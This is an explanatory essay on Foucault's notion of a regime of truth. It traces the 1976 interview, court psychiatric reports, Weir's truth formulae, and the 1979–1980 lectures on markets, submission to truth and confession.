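# Regimes of truth, the political economy of truth and the specific intellectual

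## What Foucault was asking about truth

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote about madness, medicine, prisons and sexuality, and about how experts came to know about such things. In 1976 he used "regime of truth" to mean the rules, institutions and procedures by which a society separates true statements from false ones and gives the true ones their effects. He described its modern form as a "political economy" of truth, because people produce, demand, circulate and fight over true statements. He also thought the political role of intellectuals had changed, from the writer who speaks for everyone to the "specific" intellectual, an expert who intervenes from a particular post.

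### The interview of 1976

All three ideas appear in Foucault's last answer in *Truth and Power*, an interview that Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino conducted for an Italian collection of his work. They had asked what use his work was in everyday political struggles, and what position was open to an intellectual who was neither the spokesman of an organisation nor a "master of truth".

Foucault answered that question in writing, but he called his answer confused and uncertain, asked readers to take it as a hypothesis, and ended with some propositions that he offered as suggestions for further testing. Readers who quote it as settled doctrine overlook these reservations.

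Extracts from the answer first appeared in the French weekly *Politique-Hebdo* on 29 November 1976, under a title that means "The political function of the intellectual". Colin Gordon's *Bibliography* (1980) lists the article as an excerpt from the French version of the interview. An English translation, *The political function of the intellectual* (1977), followed in the journal *Radical Philosophy* the next summer. Its headnote gives the same date for the French extracts but describes their source as a preface to a forthcoming Italian book. The two descriptions are consistent because the interview opens that book, *Microfisica del potere*, which Einaudi published in Turin in 1977.

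Part of the interview was published before the full text. The journal *L'Arc* printed another French version in 1977. Gordon, who translated the full interview for Foucault's *Power/Knowledge* (1980), calls the *L'Arc* version "shortened and mutilated" in that book. Edgardo Castro, who edited the Spanish *Microfísica del poder* (2019), explains that it left out some questions and ran some answers together.

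### Why he studied psychiatry before physics

Foucault traced his question to his student years in the early 1950s, when French intellectuals were arguing about the political status of science. Part of the background was the Lysenko affair. Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist with a pseudoscientific theory of heredity. As Castro's edition notes, the Stalinist state promoted the theory as official doctrine and banned the teaching of its rivals, including Gregor Mendel's genetics.

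Politics had plainly influenced a science in that case, but Foucault wanted to know about ordinary circumstances, where no dictator is involved, and he had to choose which sciences to study. In *Truth and Power* he says that asking how theoretical physics or organic chemistry depends on a society's political and economic structures sets the threshold for an explanation impossibly high. Psychiatry looked easier because its scientific credentials were weak and psychiatrists were closely involved with institutions, economic requirements and problems of public order. He studied psychiatry in *Madness and Civilisation* (1961) and then medicine in *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963). Medicine had a much firmer scientific basis but was also closely tied to social structures.

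Don Deere's reference entry *Truth* shows what Foucault gained from studying the easier case, psychiatry. In the seventeenth century, authorities across Europe confined the mad together with the poor and others they regarded as deviant. The first doctors of mental illness developed their science in those places of confinement, where they had authority over the inmates before they had a scientific basis for understanding them. Because psychiatry had so little established theory, a historian can see the part the institution played.

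Hardly anyone on the French Left cared about Foucault's questions at the time. He thought that Marxist intellectuals wanted academic respectability and so preferred the "noble" sciences, mathematics and physics. He also suspected, without being sure, that people close to the Communist Party were avoiding the subject of internment because many of them sensed what was happening in the Soviet camps. His questions gained a political audience only around 1968.

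Starting with the easy case is sensible, but if you pick a science because its ties to institutions are conspicuous, your findings may not carry over to other sciences. In his written answer of 1976, Foucault nonetheless speaks of "each society" and of scientific discourse in general, and he does not show how the argument would apply to an equation in physics. Deere offers a narrower reading, in which Foucault was interested in the fields where human beings are the object of knowledge, rather than in science as such. On that reading, the choice of psychiatry is no accident, and the general claims need more support than psychiatry can give them.

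### Statement, discourse, institution, power

Foucault uses four ordinary words in special ways. The smallest unit is the **statement**, which is not the same as a sentence or a proposition, as SparkNotes' *Defining the Statement* explains in its summary of his book *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969). A graph, a botanical table or an equation can be a statement, and one proposition can work differently in two fields. Foucault also gives the example of the letters A, Z, E, R, T, the first keys on a French typewriter. They are only keys on the machine, but the same letters printed in a typing manual are a statement of the order that French keyboards follow, because there they stand among other statements and a reader can use them as information.

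A **discourse** is a body of statements that people produce under the same rules. SparkNotes' *The Description of Statements* quotes the definition "the group of statements that belong to a single system of formation". There are biological, chemical and legal discourses. The rules cover which objects people may talk about, and which concepts and methods they may use. Foucault (1972) gives botany as an example in *The Discourse on Language*, the English text of his 1970 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. In the sixteenth century, a botanist could still write about what a plant symbolised. From the end of the seventeenth, a claim had to concern such matters as the plant's visible structure, its resemblances to other plants or the behaviour of its fluids to count as botany. Claims about symbolism were no longer part of botany, though nobody had needed to refute them.

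Foucault never defines **institution** in these texts, and he uses the word loosely. In the 1970 lecture he mentions teaching, publishing, libraries, learned societies and laboratories as supports for what he calls the will to truth. In the interview he adds the hospital, the asylum and the university. A fair definition would be any lasting organisation whose members maintain the rules of a discourse, for instance by training newcomers or deciding who may speak on a subject.

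Foucault uses **power** to mean the many relations through which people shape what others do, in families, schools and clinics as well as in government. He departs furthest from common usage here, since most people picture power as a ruler or a law that forbids. He thought this covered only a small part of power, and asks in *Truth and Power* whether anyone would really obey those in power if they only ever said no. The state matters, but he thought it could work only by building on relations that already exist elsewhere.

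Power in this sense also produces things, including knowledge. Foucault's example is the eighteenth-century campaign against masturbation. He argues that manuals for parents discussed children's sexuality constantly, whereas the usual account holds that bourgeois society silenced the subject until Freud. The manuals may well have been meant to prevent children from having a sexuality, but in practice they taught parents to watch their children's bodies and taught children that their own sex was a problem. They also produced a large literature and expertise on the subject they were meant to suppress. In the same interview, Foucault admits that his own early book on madness had relied on the idea he was now rejecting, by imagining a living madness that psychiatrists had silenced.

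### Why he avoided the word "ideology"

Marxists already used the word "ideology" to describe the tie between knowledge and interest. An ideology is, roughly, a set of ideas that serves a class or a ruling order while passing for neutral truth. To call psychiatry ideological is to say that it looks like science but protects the social order. Foucault gave three reasons for using the word with care.

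Foucault's first objection to the notion of "ideology" was that it always stands in contrast to something that is supposed to count as truth. Anyone who uses it has begun sorting a discourse into a scientific part and the rest. He wanted instead to study how people come to treat claims as true within discourses that, he says, are "neither true nor false" in themselves. This description makes more sense for a whole way of talking than for individual claims, where it is hard to accept because "this patient has a fever" is surely true or false. Humoral medicine, as a vocabulary and a set of methods, is not the kind of thing that can be true or false, although many of the claims doctors made in it were false.

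Foucault also objected that ideology refers back to a subject, someone whose consciousness the ideas distort. He thought that this subject needed explaining too. Deere describes how the doctors who freed the mad from their chains in France also led them to recognise themselves as ill. The patient who says "I am sick" has learned to be that kind of person, and a theory that starts from an already formed mind that bad ideas then distort does not explain how the patient learned this.

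The last reason is that Marxist theory treats ideology as secondary, an effect of the economic base. Foucault held that the modern regime of truth was a condition for capitalism's formation and development, so it could hardly be a mere by-product of capitalism. He asserts this large historical claim in a single line of the interview.

Foucault concludes only that people should use the word "ideology" with caution. In his closing propositions, he says that the regime of truth is not "merely" ideological, which leaves room for it to be partly so. His position still changes the critic's job. Deere contrasts it with the slogan "speak truth to power", which implies that truth stands outside power and can bring it down by exposing it. A critic of psychiatry who follows Foucault will spend less time looking for false claims by psychiatrists and more time examining how they gained the final authority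 to decide who is mad.

### Truth as rules and truth as facts

Foucault's 1976 answer depends on a definition he gives near its end. He uses "truth" to mean the rules by which people separate the true from the false and attach particular effects of power to the true, not "the ensemble of truths which are to be discovered and accepted".

Foucault's more alarming sentences are much less so if "truth" is read, by that definition, as the rules for deciding what counts as true. "Truth is already power" then means that people who apply such rules exercise power over others, which is hard to dispute. Without the definition, it sounds like a denial that there are any facts. Because Foucault keeps using the word "truth", a reader can agree to the modest claim about rules and come away believing the drastic one about facts. Philosophy Now's *Foucaults Elephant* criticizes him, with some justice, for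 not always making clear whether truth is relative to discourse.

Foucault is clearer in his inaugural lecture, *The Discourse on Language*. He says that at the level of the individual proposition, the division between true and false is neither arbitrary nor the work of institutions. History and institutions instead affect which kinds of claim people take seriously as candidates for truth. Borrowing a phrase from the historian of science Georges Canguilhem, he says a proposition must be "within the true" before anyone can pronounce it true or false.

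Foucault's example is Mendel, who worked out from his pea plants in the 1860s how traits pass between generations. Mendel treated the hereditary trait as an object separate from the species and from the sex that transmits it, and followed it statistically across generations. Biologists of the time had no concepts or methods for such an object. According to Foucault, Mendel "spoke the truth" but was not "within the true" of the biology of his day. About thirty years earlier, the botanist Matthias Schleiden had denied that plants reproduce sexually. He was wrong, but in a way that his colleagues could recognise and correct, and Foucault calls this a "disciplined error".

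Foucault mentions Lysenko for another purpose, but the case is relevant here too. Lysenko's theory was false, even though it had official backing and the state removed its competitors from the classroom. A claim's standing is therefore separate from its truth, and it can have either without the other.

Foucault does not explain what made Mendel right, and he seems to have thought this was somebody else's subject. Synthetic Zero's *Foucault’s Fearless Speech* (2014) quotes lectures from near the end of his life, in which he said that he had set out to analyse truth-telling as an activity, not the criteria by which anyone could recognise a true statement.

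Some readers, such as Deere, take Foucault to be saying more than this. Deere holds that Foucault displaces the traditional view of truth as a match between what we say and a world that was already there, and that with madness, the rules help to produce the reality they describe. That is plausible for psychiatry, where a diagnosis can change how a patient lives and thinks of himself, but much less so for peas, which inherited their traits the same way before and after biologists accepted Mendel. The modest reading, that Foucault describes how claims gain standing and leaves their truth to other methods, is plausible in both cases.

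A medical certificate illustrates the difference. Suppose an employee has influenza and her employer pays sick leave only to people with a doctor's note. Her influenza is a fact about her body, but whether the payroll office counts her as "unfit for work until Friday" depends on rules. A licensed doctor has to say so on the proper form, in terms that other doctors recognise, and usually after an examination. Her neighbour could say the same thing and be right, but the employer would not grant her sick pay on the neighbour's word.

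The doctor's signature certifies the claim, so the employer can rely on it without checking. It also has some of the productive effect that Foucault had in mind, since it turns a woman in bed into a patient on sick leave, with an entry in a medical record and perhaps a place in the national statistics. She can be ill without the certificate, as Mendel was right without an audience, and a colleague can have one while perfectly well.

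Now suppose we learn that the company pays the doctor and that he sends most people back to work. This is a good reason to get a second opinion, and perhaps to change who signs the forms, but somebody still has to examine this employee to find out whether she has influenza.

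## The five parts of a regime of truth

In *Truth and Power*, Foucault lists five parts of a regime of truth. Each society, he writes, has types of discourse that it "accepts and makes function as true". It has mechanisms and "instances" for telling true statements from false ones (the translator kept the French word "instances", which means authorities such as courts). It also has ways to sanction both kinds of statement, techniques that it values for acquiring truth, and people whose status entitles them to say what counts as true. A sick note, for example, is accepted only because several arrangements of this kind hold at once.

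Foucault lists the five parts in one sentence, without an example. But the year before, he had described a case with all five: the psychiatrist's report on a defendant in a French criminal court. He discussed it in the opening lectures of his 1975 course at the Collège de France and in the first chapter of *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison.

### A psychiatrist's report in court

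Foucault began the course by reading such reports aloud, and his audience laughed. The longest, dated to 1955 in *Les anormaux* (Foucault, 2012), is about Jacques Algarron, whose lover, Denise Labbé, had killed her small daughter. Prosecutors accused Algarron of inciting her. The psychiatrists wrote that they could not take sides on his guilt, so they would reason on the assumption that he had influenced her. They described him as an illegitimate child with too much pride, who loved paradox and disorder and collected mistresses. They found in him some "bovarysme", a term from Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* for imagining oneself grander than one is. At the end they reported no mental illness and declared him fully responsible.

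The type of discourse the court accepted here was psychiatry, as a branch of medical science. Much of the psychiatric report is gossip about a man's vanity and love affairs that a neighbour could have supplied. It came before the court as science because qualified people had written it as members of a scientific institution.

Judges and jurors had the job of telling true from false, and their method had changed since the eighteenth century, when French courts followed a system of "legal proof". Judges added up full proofs, half-proofs and slighter indications to see whether they reached the total needed for a conviction, and three-quarters of a proof could earn three-quarters of a penalty. Critics including Voltaire and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria attacked this arithmetic, and revolutionary lawmakers replaced it with *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. Jurors may now consider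 any evidence that would persuade a reasonable person, but they must be certain before they convict.

In Foucault's list, a sanction is whatever follows when people accept a statement as true or reject it as false. Under article 64 of the penal code of 1810, there was no crime if the defendant was insane at the time of the act. A court that accepted the statement "he was insane" had to drop the case, and doctors took over. If it rejected the statement, he faced the full penalty. Since 1958, experts have also had to say whether the defendant is dangerous, whether punishment would work on him and whether he is curable, and their answers affect where he is sent and for how long.

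To reach such answers, the psychiatrists reconstructed a life. Foucault points out how often they used the word "already". In a report from around 1960 on Georges Rapin, who had murdered his mistress, three eminent psychiatrists wrote that as a child he tyrannised his parents, was already persuading schoolmates to skip lessons, and was already showing off revolvers at school. Most of these acts were not offences, but together they made Rapin resemble his crime before he had committed it. The court sentenced him to death, and he was guillotined. Foucault does not explain how a technique for acquiring truth differs from a mechanism for telling true from false. The simplest distinction is that the psychiatrists use the biography to produce a statement, and the jury decides whether to accept it.

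The last part is the expert's status. Foucault argues that although jurors were officially free to weigh all evidence, reports by sworn police officers and experts carried a presumption of truth because of who had made them. He calls a discourse or person "grotesque" when their status gives them power that their own quality should rule out, and he thought the court psychiatrist fitted this definition. He told his audience that few psychiatrists would dare to sign such reports in their ordinary practice.

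To call a report grotesque, Foucault needs a standard of quality separate from the report's standing in court. He uses the ordinary psychiatry of his day, so his own argument depends on the distinction between the quality of a statement and the power an institution gives it. His evidence is also thin. He read from a handful of reports he had selected himself, and he anticipated the complaint that he had chosen them maliciously. He answered that psychiatrists' reports to the courts had matched the medical knowledge of the time in the 1810s and 1820s but had since fallen behind it. That may be true, but it doesn't show how typical the Algarron report was.

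### Changing one part

French law provides some rough natural experiments, in which one part changed while the others stayed more or less where they were.

One of the five parts concerns the sanction. In the early nineteenth century, provincial juries regularly acquitted defendants accused of infanticide because a conviction meant death. In 1832 lawmakers let juries reduce the sentence by finding extenuating circumstances. Their aim was to stop the acquittals, not to be lenient, and Foucault reports that juries did become more severe, though he gives no figures. If he is right, the same kind of jury, hearing the same kind of evidence, became more willing to declare a woman guilty once that statement no longer led to her execution.

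The reform also unintentionally brought back the old practice of imposing a partial penalty for a partial proof. Jurors who had strong evidence but were not certain should have acquitted, but they could now convict and reduce the sentence.

The question that courts put to the expert also changed. Article 64 required a yes or no about the defendant's state of mind at the moment of the act. In 1905 the justice minister, Joseph Chaumié, told psychiatrists in a circular that legal responsibility was too hard for them to determine, and that they should look for mental anomalies that might be connected with the offence. The questions about danger and cure followed in 1958. Psychiatrists kept their status and their place in court, but their technique had to change. Establishing whether a man was delirious on a particular night doesn't show whether he will be dangerous in ten years, so his character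 and childhood became relevant. In the words of *Discipline and Punish*, the psychiatrist is now "not an expert in responsibility, but an adviser on punishment".

Foucault illustrates a change of status with a petition from 1728, in which a mother asks the authorities to confine her son at Bicêtre, an institution near Paris. She calls him a libertine and a rogue who stole from her every day and then pretended to have a religious vocation to get more money out of her. Foucault expected his listeners to recognise exactly the language of the modern court psychiatrist. But the mother wrote as a supplicant who needed a royal order, while the psychiatrist makes the same sort of complaint with the status of a scientist. The comparison isn't clean, since the deciding authority is different too, but it shows how little of the psychiatrist's report's weight comes from its content.

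### The circle between truth and power

A few paragraphs after the list, Foucault proposes that truth is in a "circular relation" with power. Systems of power produce and sustain truth, which in turn has effects of power that extend it.

In the courtroom, the circle begins when judges call in psychiatrists and give weight to their reports. The reports give the court power over the defendant's whole character, where the penal code had given it power only over his act. Foucault argues that a judge who sentences on such a report is punishing irregular conduct that no law forbids. Once a sentence depends on what a person is like and may become, the court needs more people who can assess that. *Discipline and Punish* describes a crowd of "subsidiary" judges, among them psychologists, educators and prison staff, some of whom can affect a punishment long after the trial.

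Experts could even influence the decision about who had committed a crime. Foucault mentions a recent murder with two suspects, a prominent local businessman and a youth of about eighteen or twenty. One pair of psychiatrists noted the businessman's degrees, his military service and his fondness for tennis and sailing. Another pair found the youth immature and unbalanced, and suggested how sexual revulsion might have led him to kill. Both reports went to the judges who had to decide which suspect to send for trial. Foucault had not seen the full report on the businessman, so he quoted the prosecutors' summary.

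The circle probably can't be tested in its most general form. *Discipline and Punish* holds that every relation of power has a corresponding field of knowledge, and that all knowledge both presupposes and creates relations of power. Because Foucault uses "power" so broadly, any knowledge that someone teaches or pays for will involve some of it. The claim is then as true of plumbing as it is of psychiatry, so we learn nothing about either from it.

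We can test it if we name an institution in advance and ask about each half of the circle separately. Does the institution's power affect which statements people accept when the evidence stays the same? And does accepting those statements increase the institution's power?

The infanticide trials suggest that the answer to the first question is yes. The courts' power to impose the death penalty affected what juries would accept as true, but it made them refuse the verdict that would have led to an execution. That power therefore undermined the truth it depended on, until lawmakers intervened in 1832.

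On the second question, article 64 as originally written is a counterexample, because a court that accepted that a defendant was insane lost its power over him. A defender of Foucault could reply that the asylum then gained power over him, so power as a whole lost nothing. Some judges of the time reasoned this way, remarking that a man was no more likely to get out of an asylum than out of prison. But if a gain by any institution can make up for a loss by another, no case can count against the circle, which is again the version that nobody can test. The later history of the article offers Foucault a better reply. France's highest appeal court ruled several times that insanity meant dismissing the case, but the ordinary courts went on treating defendants as both guilty and mad, and so kept control of people whom the law required them to release.

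If Foucault has the history right, the circle seems to hold for French criminal courts and their psychiatrists from roughly the 1830s. Extending it to other institutions would take separate evidence. The circle explains why a court would listen to psychiatrists who had declined to say whether Algarron talked Labbé into killing her child, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether he did.

### Weir's four kinds of truth

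Both the list and the circle treat truth as one sort of thing. The sociologist Lorna Weir (2008), in *The Concept of Truth Regime*, objects that Foucault took all modern truth to be scientific or nearly so, and assumed that it always strengthens power. She thinks that several kinds of truth exist side by side in modern societies and sometimes compete. She calls them "truth formulae", and she identifies each by how words relate to things, by what the opposite of truth is, and by the place of the person speaking and of any persons within the text. (When a parent reads *The Three Bears* aloud, the parent is the speaker and the bears are the persons in the text.)

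| Formula | Where it is at home | Words and things | Opposite of truth | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veridical | The sciences | Things come first and words describe them | Error | A trained inquirer who drops out of the text |
| Symbolic | Religion, politics, law | Words make present what nobody can see | Incoherence or disorder | An authorised speaker, essential to the claim |
| Governmental | Economics, psychiatry and other knowledge for managing people | Words describe things and also help to bring them about | Error and disorder together | Often an official body, such as "this Commission" |
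| Mundane | Everyday life | Things are plainly there and words fit them | Lies | Everyone |

Symbolic truth is the least familiar of these. Weir's political example is "the people" in a democracy, which nobody can point to and which exists as a political actor only when someone represents it. One of her examples of mundane truth is forgetting to buy milk on the way home, which is a mistake but not a lie.

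The governmental formula describes Algarron's psychiatrists rather well. They answered a question they could get wrong, whether he was mentally ill, but spent most of their pages on his failure to fit into an orderly life. Foucault had noticed this mixture. In the 1975 lectures, which Weir does not cite, he describes such reports as having scientific status while following the rules of neither science nor law. Weir's charge of uniformity applies better to the 1976 interview.

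Weir applies her scheme to the American dispute over "intelligent design", the view that an intelligent cause explains certain features of living things and the universe better than an undirected process such as natural selection. Its main promoter is the Discovery Institute, a non-profit organisation that stated in a strategy document its aim of defeating "scientific materialism". The institute's supporters wanted schools to teach the idea in science lessons as a rival to evolution. The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered that, before lessons on evolution, teachers read out a statement presenting intelligent design as a challenge to the theory. Parents sued, and in 2005 a federal court ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design was religious and not scientific, so requiring schools to teach it violated the Constitution.

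Weir sees this as a symbolic claim presented as a veridical one. The designer is invisible and known only through the institute's account, which offers coherence to people who feel that science has left the world without meaning. If the campaign had succeeded, scientists would have had to find design in their experiments, and a theory could have been rejected for making the universe look disorderly, even if it fitted the data well. She adds that most Christian churches have no such quarrel with evolution and that the two kinds of truth usually coexist peacefully.

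Her test for telling them apart is weaker than her description of the dispute. Science also deals with things that people first know only through somebody's account of them. Nobody could see what Mendel's peas passed on to their offspring, but other people could grow peas and count them. Weir reports the corresponding complaint against intelligent design, that its supporters had done no research and published no peer-reviewed article proving it. This is a complaint about technique, the fourth item on Foucault's list. The rest of the list also fits the case, with a federal court as the deciding authority and a constitutional ban as the sanction. Because the court was deciding what kind of claim intelligent design was, its ruling leaves open whether a designer exists.

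Weir adds an explanation of why the two sides could not settle the matter. Evidence of error is decisive against a veridical claim but has little effect on a symbolic one, whose supporters worry about disorder. A single account of the five parts for "American society" as a whole would miss this, because scientists and the Discovery Institute would each fill them in differently. Foucault's plural phrase "types of discourse" allows for such differences, though he did little with it.

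She also treats Foucault's circle, in which truth and power sustain each other, as one possible relation between them that has to be looked for case by case. Mundane truths can sustain power or damage it. They need no laboratory or licence, so people without power can use them against the powerful. Her example comes from the researcher Megan Boler's interviews with bloggers critical of the Iraq war. One had been stationed in Iraq and found that the news did not reflect what was happening, so he wrote down what he saw. Voters can also remove officials they believe have lied to them.

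### When Foucault used the term

Weir is wrong to write that Foucault introduced "truth regime" in a single interview in 1976 and then abandoned it forever. The philosopher Daniele Lorenzini (2016), in *Daniele Lorenzini on On the Government of the Living*, finds its first appearance a year earlier, in the opening chapter of *Discipline and Punish*. English readers could easily miss it because the translation has "a whole new system of truth" in what is probably the passage he means, where Foucault describes how milder punishments brought new objects and new roles into criminal justice. Harcourt (2023), in a French notice on the book, lists "régimes de vérité" that depend on legal forms among its new concepts.

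Foucault also used the expression in his lecture of 8 January 1975, where he contrasted the old "regime" of fractional proofs with the "régime de la vérité universelle" that replaced it, in which any reasonable person can recognise the truth. He was already using the term to compare two ways of proving guilt, neither of which is a science. Weir, by contrast, believes that Foucault devised it to think about natural scientists as intellectuals, and that this is why he tied it so closely to science.

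He also kept using the term after 1976. *What is a “Regime of Truth”?* (Lorenzini, 2015) follows it through works from 1975 to 1980, and *Qu’est-ce qu’un « régime de vérité » ?* (Olivier Guerrier) follows it into Foucault's last period, when he applied it to early Christianity and antiquity. The term is central to his 1980 lectures, *On the Government of the Living*, in which he redefined it around individuals' obligations towards truth. Weir could hardly have read those lectures in a published edition, since according to *Anarcheology and the Emergence of the Alethurgic Subject*, the French text came out in 2012, four years after her article, and the English translation in 2014.

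## Why people accept a truth: Foucault's revisions of 1979 and 1980

French judges listened to psychiatrists partly because the law required them to put certain questions to an expert. Most of the truths people live by have no such legal backing, and Foucault's 1976 account explains little about why people accept them. He returned to the subject in two of his annual lecture courses at the Collège de France. In 1979 he described how governments came to accept market prices as a check on their own policies. In 1980 he asked what obliges a person to accept any truth at all, and he changed his definition of a regime of truth to fit the answer.

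### When prices became a test of government

In *The Birth of Biopolitics*, the published text of his 1979 course, Foucault starts from the markets of the Middle Ages and the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Officials regulated which goods could be brought to market, how they were made, what duties sellers paid and what prices they charged. A price was supposed to be just, meaning that it bore a proper relation to the work done, the merchant's needs and what customers could afford. The rules were also meant to let at least some of the poorest people buy basic foods, and officials protected buyers from fraud. Foucault calls this kind of market a site of jurisdiction, because people expected it to deliver justice.

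Around the middle of the eighteenth century, economic writers argued that markets follow spontaneous mechanisms, which interference only distorts. They thought that trading, if left alone, settles on a price that reflects the relation between the cost of production and demand. The French economist Boisguilbert called this the "natural" price, and the physiocrats, a later school of French economists, called it the "good" price. Foucault argues that the natural price gave people a standard for telling correct government measures from mistaken ones, and this is what he means by calling the market a "site of veridiction". He doesn't think that a price can itself be true or false.

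Suppose that bread doubles in price after a bad harvest. A magistrate of the old school asks whether somebody has been wronged. He looks for a hoarder or a cheat, and may order the bakers to charge less. An official of the new school instead takes the high price as a sign that grain is scarce. If the town caps the price and merchants take their grain elsewhere, he concludes from the empty stalls that the cap was an error.

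On Foucault's account, ministers had not simply fallen under the spell of economic theory. Economists mattered because they pointed out where a government should look to find out whether it was governing well, and the place to look was the market. This makes the market an odd fit for the list of five parts, since no trader has the status of someone entitled to say what is true. (Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, later applied the same idea to forecasts.)

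Foucault also declines to name a cause. He mentions an influx of gold, growth in population and output, more intensive farming, the arrival of technicians in government and the new theoretical treatment of economic problems. He says a historian should show how these together made the change possible, and that trying to show it was necessary would be futile. That's a reasonable way to write history, but it leaves the account hard to test, because he never says what would have prevented the change.

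The case also complicates Foucault's circle, in which truth and power sustain each other, because here a truth restrains power. He says the new kind of government is "limited by evidence, not by the freedom of individuals". The physiocrats concluded that a ruler must know in detail how the economy works and respect it, not that people had a right to trade as they liked, and they found this view compatible with enlightened despotism. A ruler who ignored prices was therefore making a mistake rather than violating a right. Foucault adds that government expanded enormously in this same period of "frugal" government, so a check on particular policies did not produce a smaller state.

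But a price is evidence of a government's mistake only if people already think that policy should follow the market. The magistrate could agree that bread is expensive because grain is scarce and still believe that the poor should eat. Going from "this is the natural price" to "so leave it alone" takes a further step that the price alone does not justify. Foucault did not dwell on that step in 1979, but a year later he made a general argument out of a very similar one.

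### "It is true, therefore I submit"

In the first lecture of his 1980 course, *On the Government of the Living*, Foucault announced that he wanted to get rid of the notion of "power/knowledge", his label for the link he had spent a decade studying, and work on "government by the truth" instead. Government here covers any organised way of directing people's conduct, including a priest's or a doctor's. He wanted to know why those who govern so often ask for more than obedience. As Lorenzini puts it, a person must say "here I am, me who obeys" and then add "this is what I am, me who obeys".

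In the new definition, a regime of truth is whatever determines "the obligations of individuals with regard to the procedures of manifestation of truth". These procedures are the ways people bring a truth to light, and *Anarcheology and the Emergence of the Alethurgic Subject* stresses that Foucault counted scientific knowledge as only one of them. The definition now concerns what an individual has to do, such as accept a proof or examine his conscience, rather than the arrangements of a whole society, which the 1976 definition described.

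Foucault then needs to show that such obligations come from somewhere other than the truth itself. His argument, as Lorenzini reports it, can be set out like this:

1. A true proposition describes how something is.
2. Submitting to it is an act. A person accepts the proposition and lets it affect what she does and how she sees herself.
3. Nothing in the structure or content of the proposition obliges anyone to perform this act. In Foucault's phrase, it is not the truth that "administers its own empire".
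4. So a person who goes from "it is true" to "I submit" relies on a commitment of her own, and the word "therefore" stands for it.
5. People acquire such commitments from their society, and societies differ. Foucault calls the "you have to" of truth a "historical-cultural problem".

A rule such as "accept whatever is true" does not close the gap, because the rule is one more statement, and somebody who agrees that it is correct must still apply it. A further rule about applying rules would have the same problem.

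Foucault could draw on his first course at the Collège, of 1970–71, to support the claim that these commitments have a history. Legg's *Subject to Truth* compares the two courses and describes Foucault's account of archaic Greece, where the parties to a dispute settled it by swearing to the gods, with no judge or witness to establish the facts. In some cases women had to throw themselves off a cliff into the sea, in the belief that a marine god would rescue those who had told the truth. By the classical period Greek courts relied on witnesses, a system that also bound people to the truth but demanded very different acts.

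Foucault means the argument to hold for logic and science too, where he thinks the "therefore" is so habitual that we hardly notice it. His example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Foucault accepts the "therefore" in that sentence as a piece of reasoning, but he is interested in a second, unstated one. It requires that whoever reasons this way be the sort of person for whom reasoning settles the matter, and in particular that they not be mad. Foucault holds that Descartes could only count as such a person because he and his society had already set the mad apart. On this view, if an inmate of an asylum said the same words, nobody would treat them as knowledge.

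The commitment is especially hard to see in science, and Lorenzini (2010), in *Para acabar con la verdad-demostración*, draws on a 1974 lecture by Foucault to explain why. Modern science rests on the assumption that there is a truth to be found about everything, and that anyone can in principle reach it with the right instruments, concepts and language. Foucault contrasts this with the oracle at Delphi, where truth came only at certain times and through certain people. A visitor to Delphi could see that he was submitting to somebody, whereas a chemist who accepts a measurement seems to submit only to the result. Yet she probably needed years of training to learn to give up a favourite theory when a measurement contradicts it.

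The strength of the argument depends on what "submit" means. If it means "believe", there seems to be no gap between judging a proof sound and submitting to it, because anyone who judges that a proof is sound already believes its conclusion. "It is true, but I don't believe it" is barely intelligible. Foucault could answer that people have to learn to accept proofs as settling questions. They do, but then the commitment comes before the judgement "it is true", whereas his "therefore" comes after it.

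If "submit" means that people let a truth direct their lives, the gap is obvious. Ariano (2023), in *Regimi di verità foucaultiani e atti linguistici austiniani*, cites an interview in which Foucault discussed attempts to treat homosexuality with hormones. The homosexuals in his account replied that they did not want the doctors' hormones, and that if they took any, they would take women's hormones, to really become women. They drew a different conclusion about how to live without having to dispute any fact about what hormones do to a body.

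### Why confession is different

Most of the 1980 course is about early Christian baptism, penance and spiritual direction, in which a believer had to tell his director everything that passed through his mind. The "therefore" is easy to see here because the Church spelled out the obligation and built practices around it.

It makes no difference who states a theorem, but only the sinner can confess his sin. He is at once the speaker, the witness to what he says and the thing he speaks about. The psychiatrists in the Algarron case could describe the defendant to the court whether or not he agreed with them, but a confession made on someone else's behalf is worthless. In *Confess and Obey*, a review of the course, Gros (2014) describes the result as an injunction to speak of oneself in order to submit better to others.

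Unlike a chemist's measurement, the search may also help to create what it finds. On Lorenzini's reading, a person who has to report every passing desire develops an inner life of hidden desires that need deciphering, and then assumes it was always there.

Foucault thought that the habit long outlived its religious setting. In 1979 he had pointed to the criminal courts, which had gone from asking the defendant "What have you done?" to asking "Who are you?", and by the end of the 1980 course he called the duty to tell the truth about oneself "one of the basic forms of our obedience". He had also argued, in the first volume of his *History of Sexuality* (1976), that people no longer feel forced to confess, because they experience confessing as a release. This is a very broad claim, extending from the early Church to modern society as a whole, and the evidence for it is uneven. Legg reports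 that classicists faulted Foucault's earlier books on antiquity for narrow sources and overgeneralisation, and that few specialists had yet responded to the lectures in any detail.

### Games of truth and regimes of truth

In *The Force of Truth* (2023), Lorenzini builds a general interpretation of Foucault on the 1980 argument. It depends on distinguishing a game of truth from a regime of truth, though the word "regime" can easily suggest both. A game of truth is the set of internal rules by which people judge statements true or false within a practice such as logic or chemistry. The name echoes Ludwig Wittgenstein's "language games", as Mordacci notes in *Daniele Lorenzini, The Force of Truth*. A regime of truth is what gets people to submit to the results. In chemistry, the game settles whether a compound is toxic, while the regime explains why a factory owner who learns that it is has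 to change his process. On this reading, Foucault was asking why some true claims get the power to govern our conduct and others do not, and he never called truth itself into question.

The 1980 lectures support this well. The new definition is about obligations and leaves out the rules for telling true from false. Foucault also told his audience, in a remark Legg quotes, that he would like to "write a history of the force of truth", though he knew he would not be able to.

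Foucault's earlier texts give much weaker support for separating games from regimes. The 1976 list includes the mechanisms for telling true statements from false ones in the regime, alongside the sanctions. In January 1979 Foucault defined a "regime of veridiction" as the rules for establishing "which statements in a given discourse can be described as true or false", which is almost exactly what Lorenzini means by a game. Deere's entry *Truth* treats the two words as interchangeable and writes of a "regime (or game)". The separation is therefore best taken as a reconstruction that is faithful to what Foucault said in 1980 but tidier than anything he had said before.

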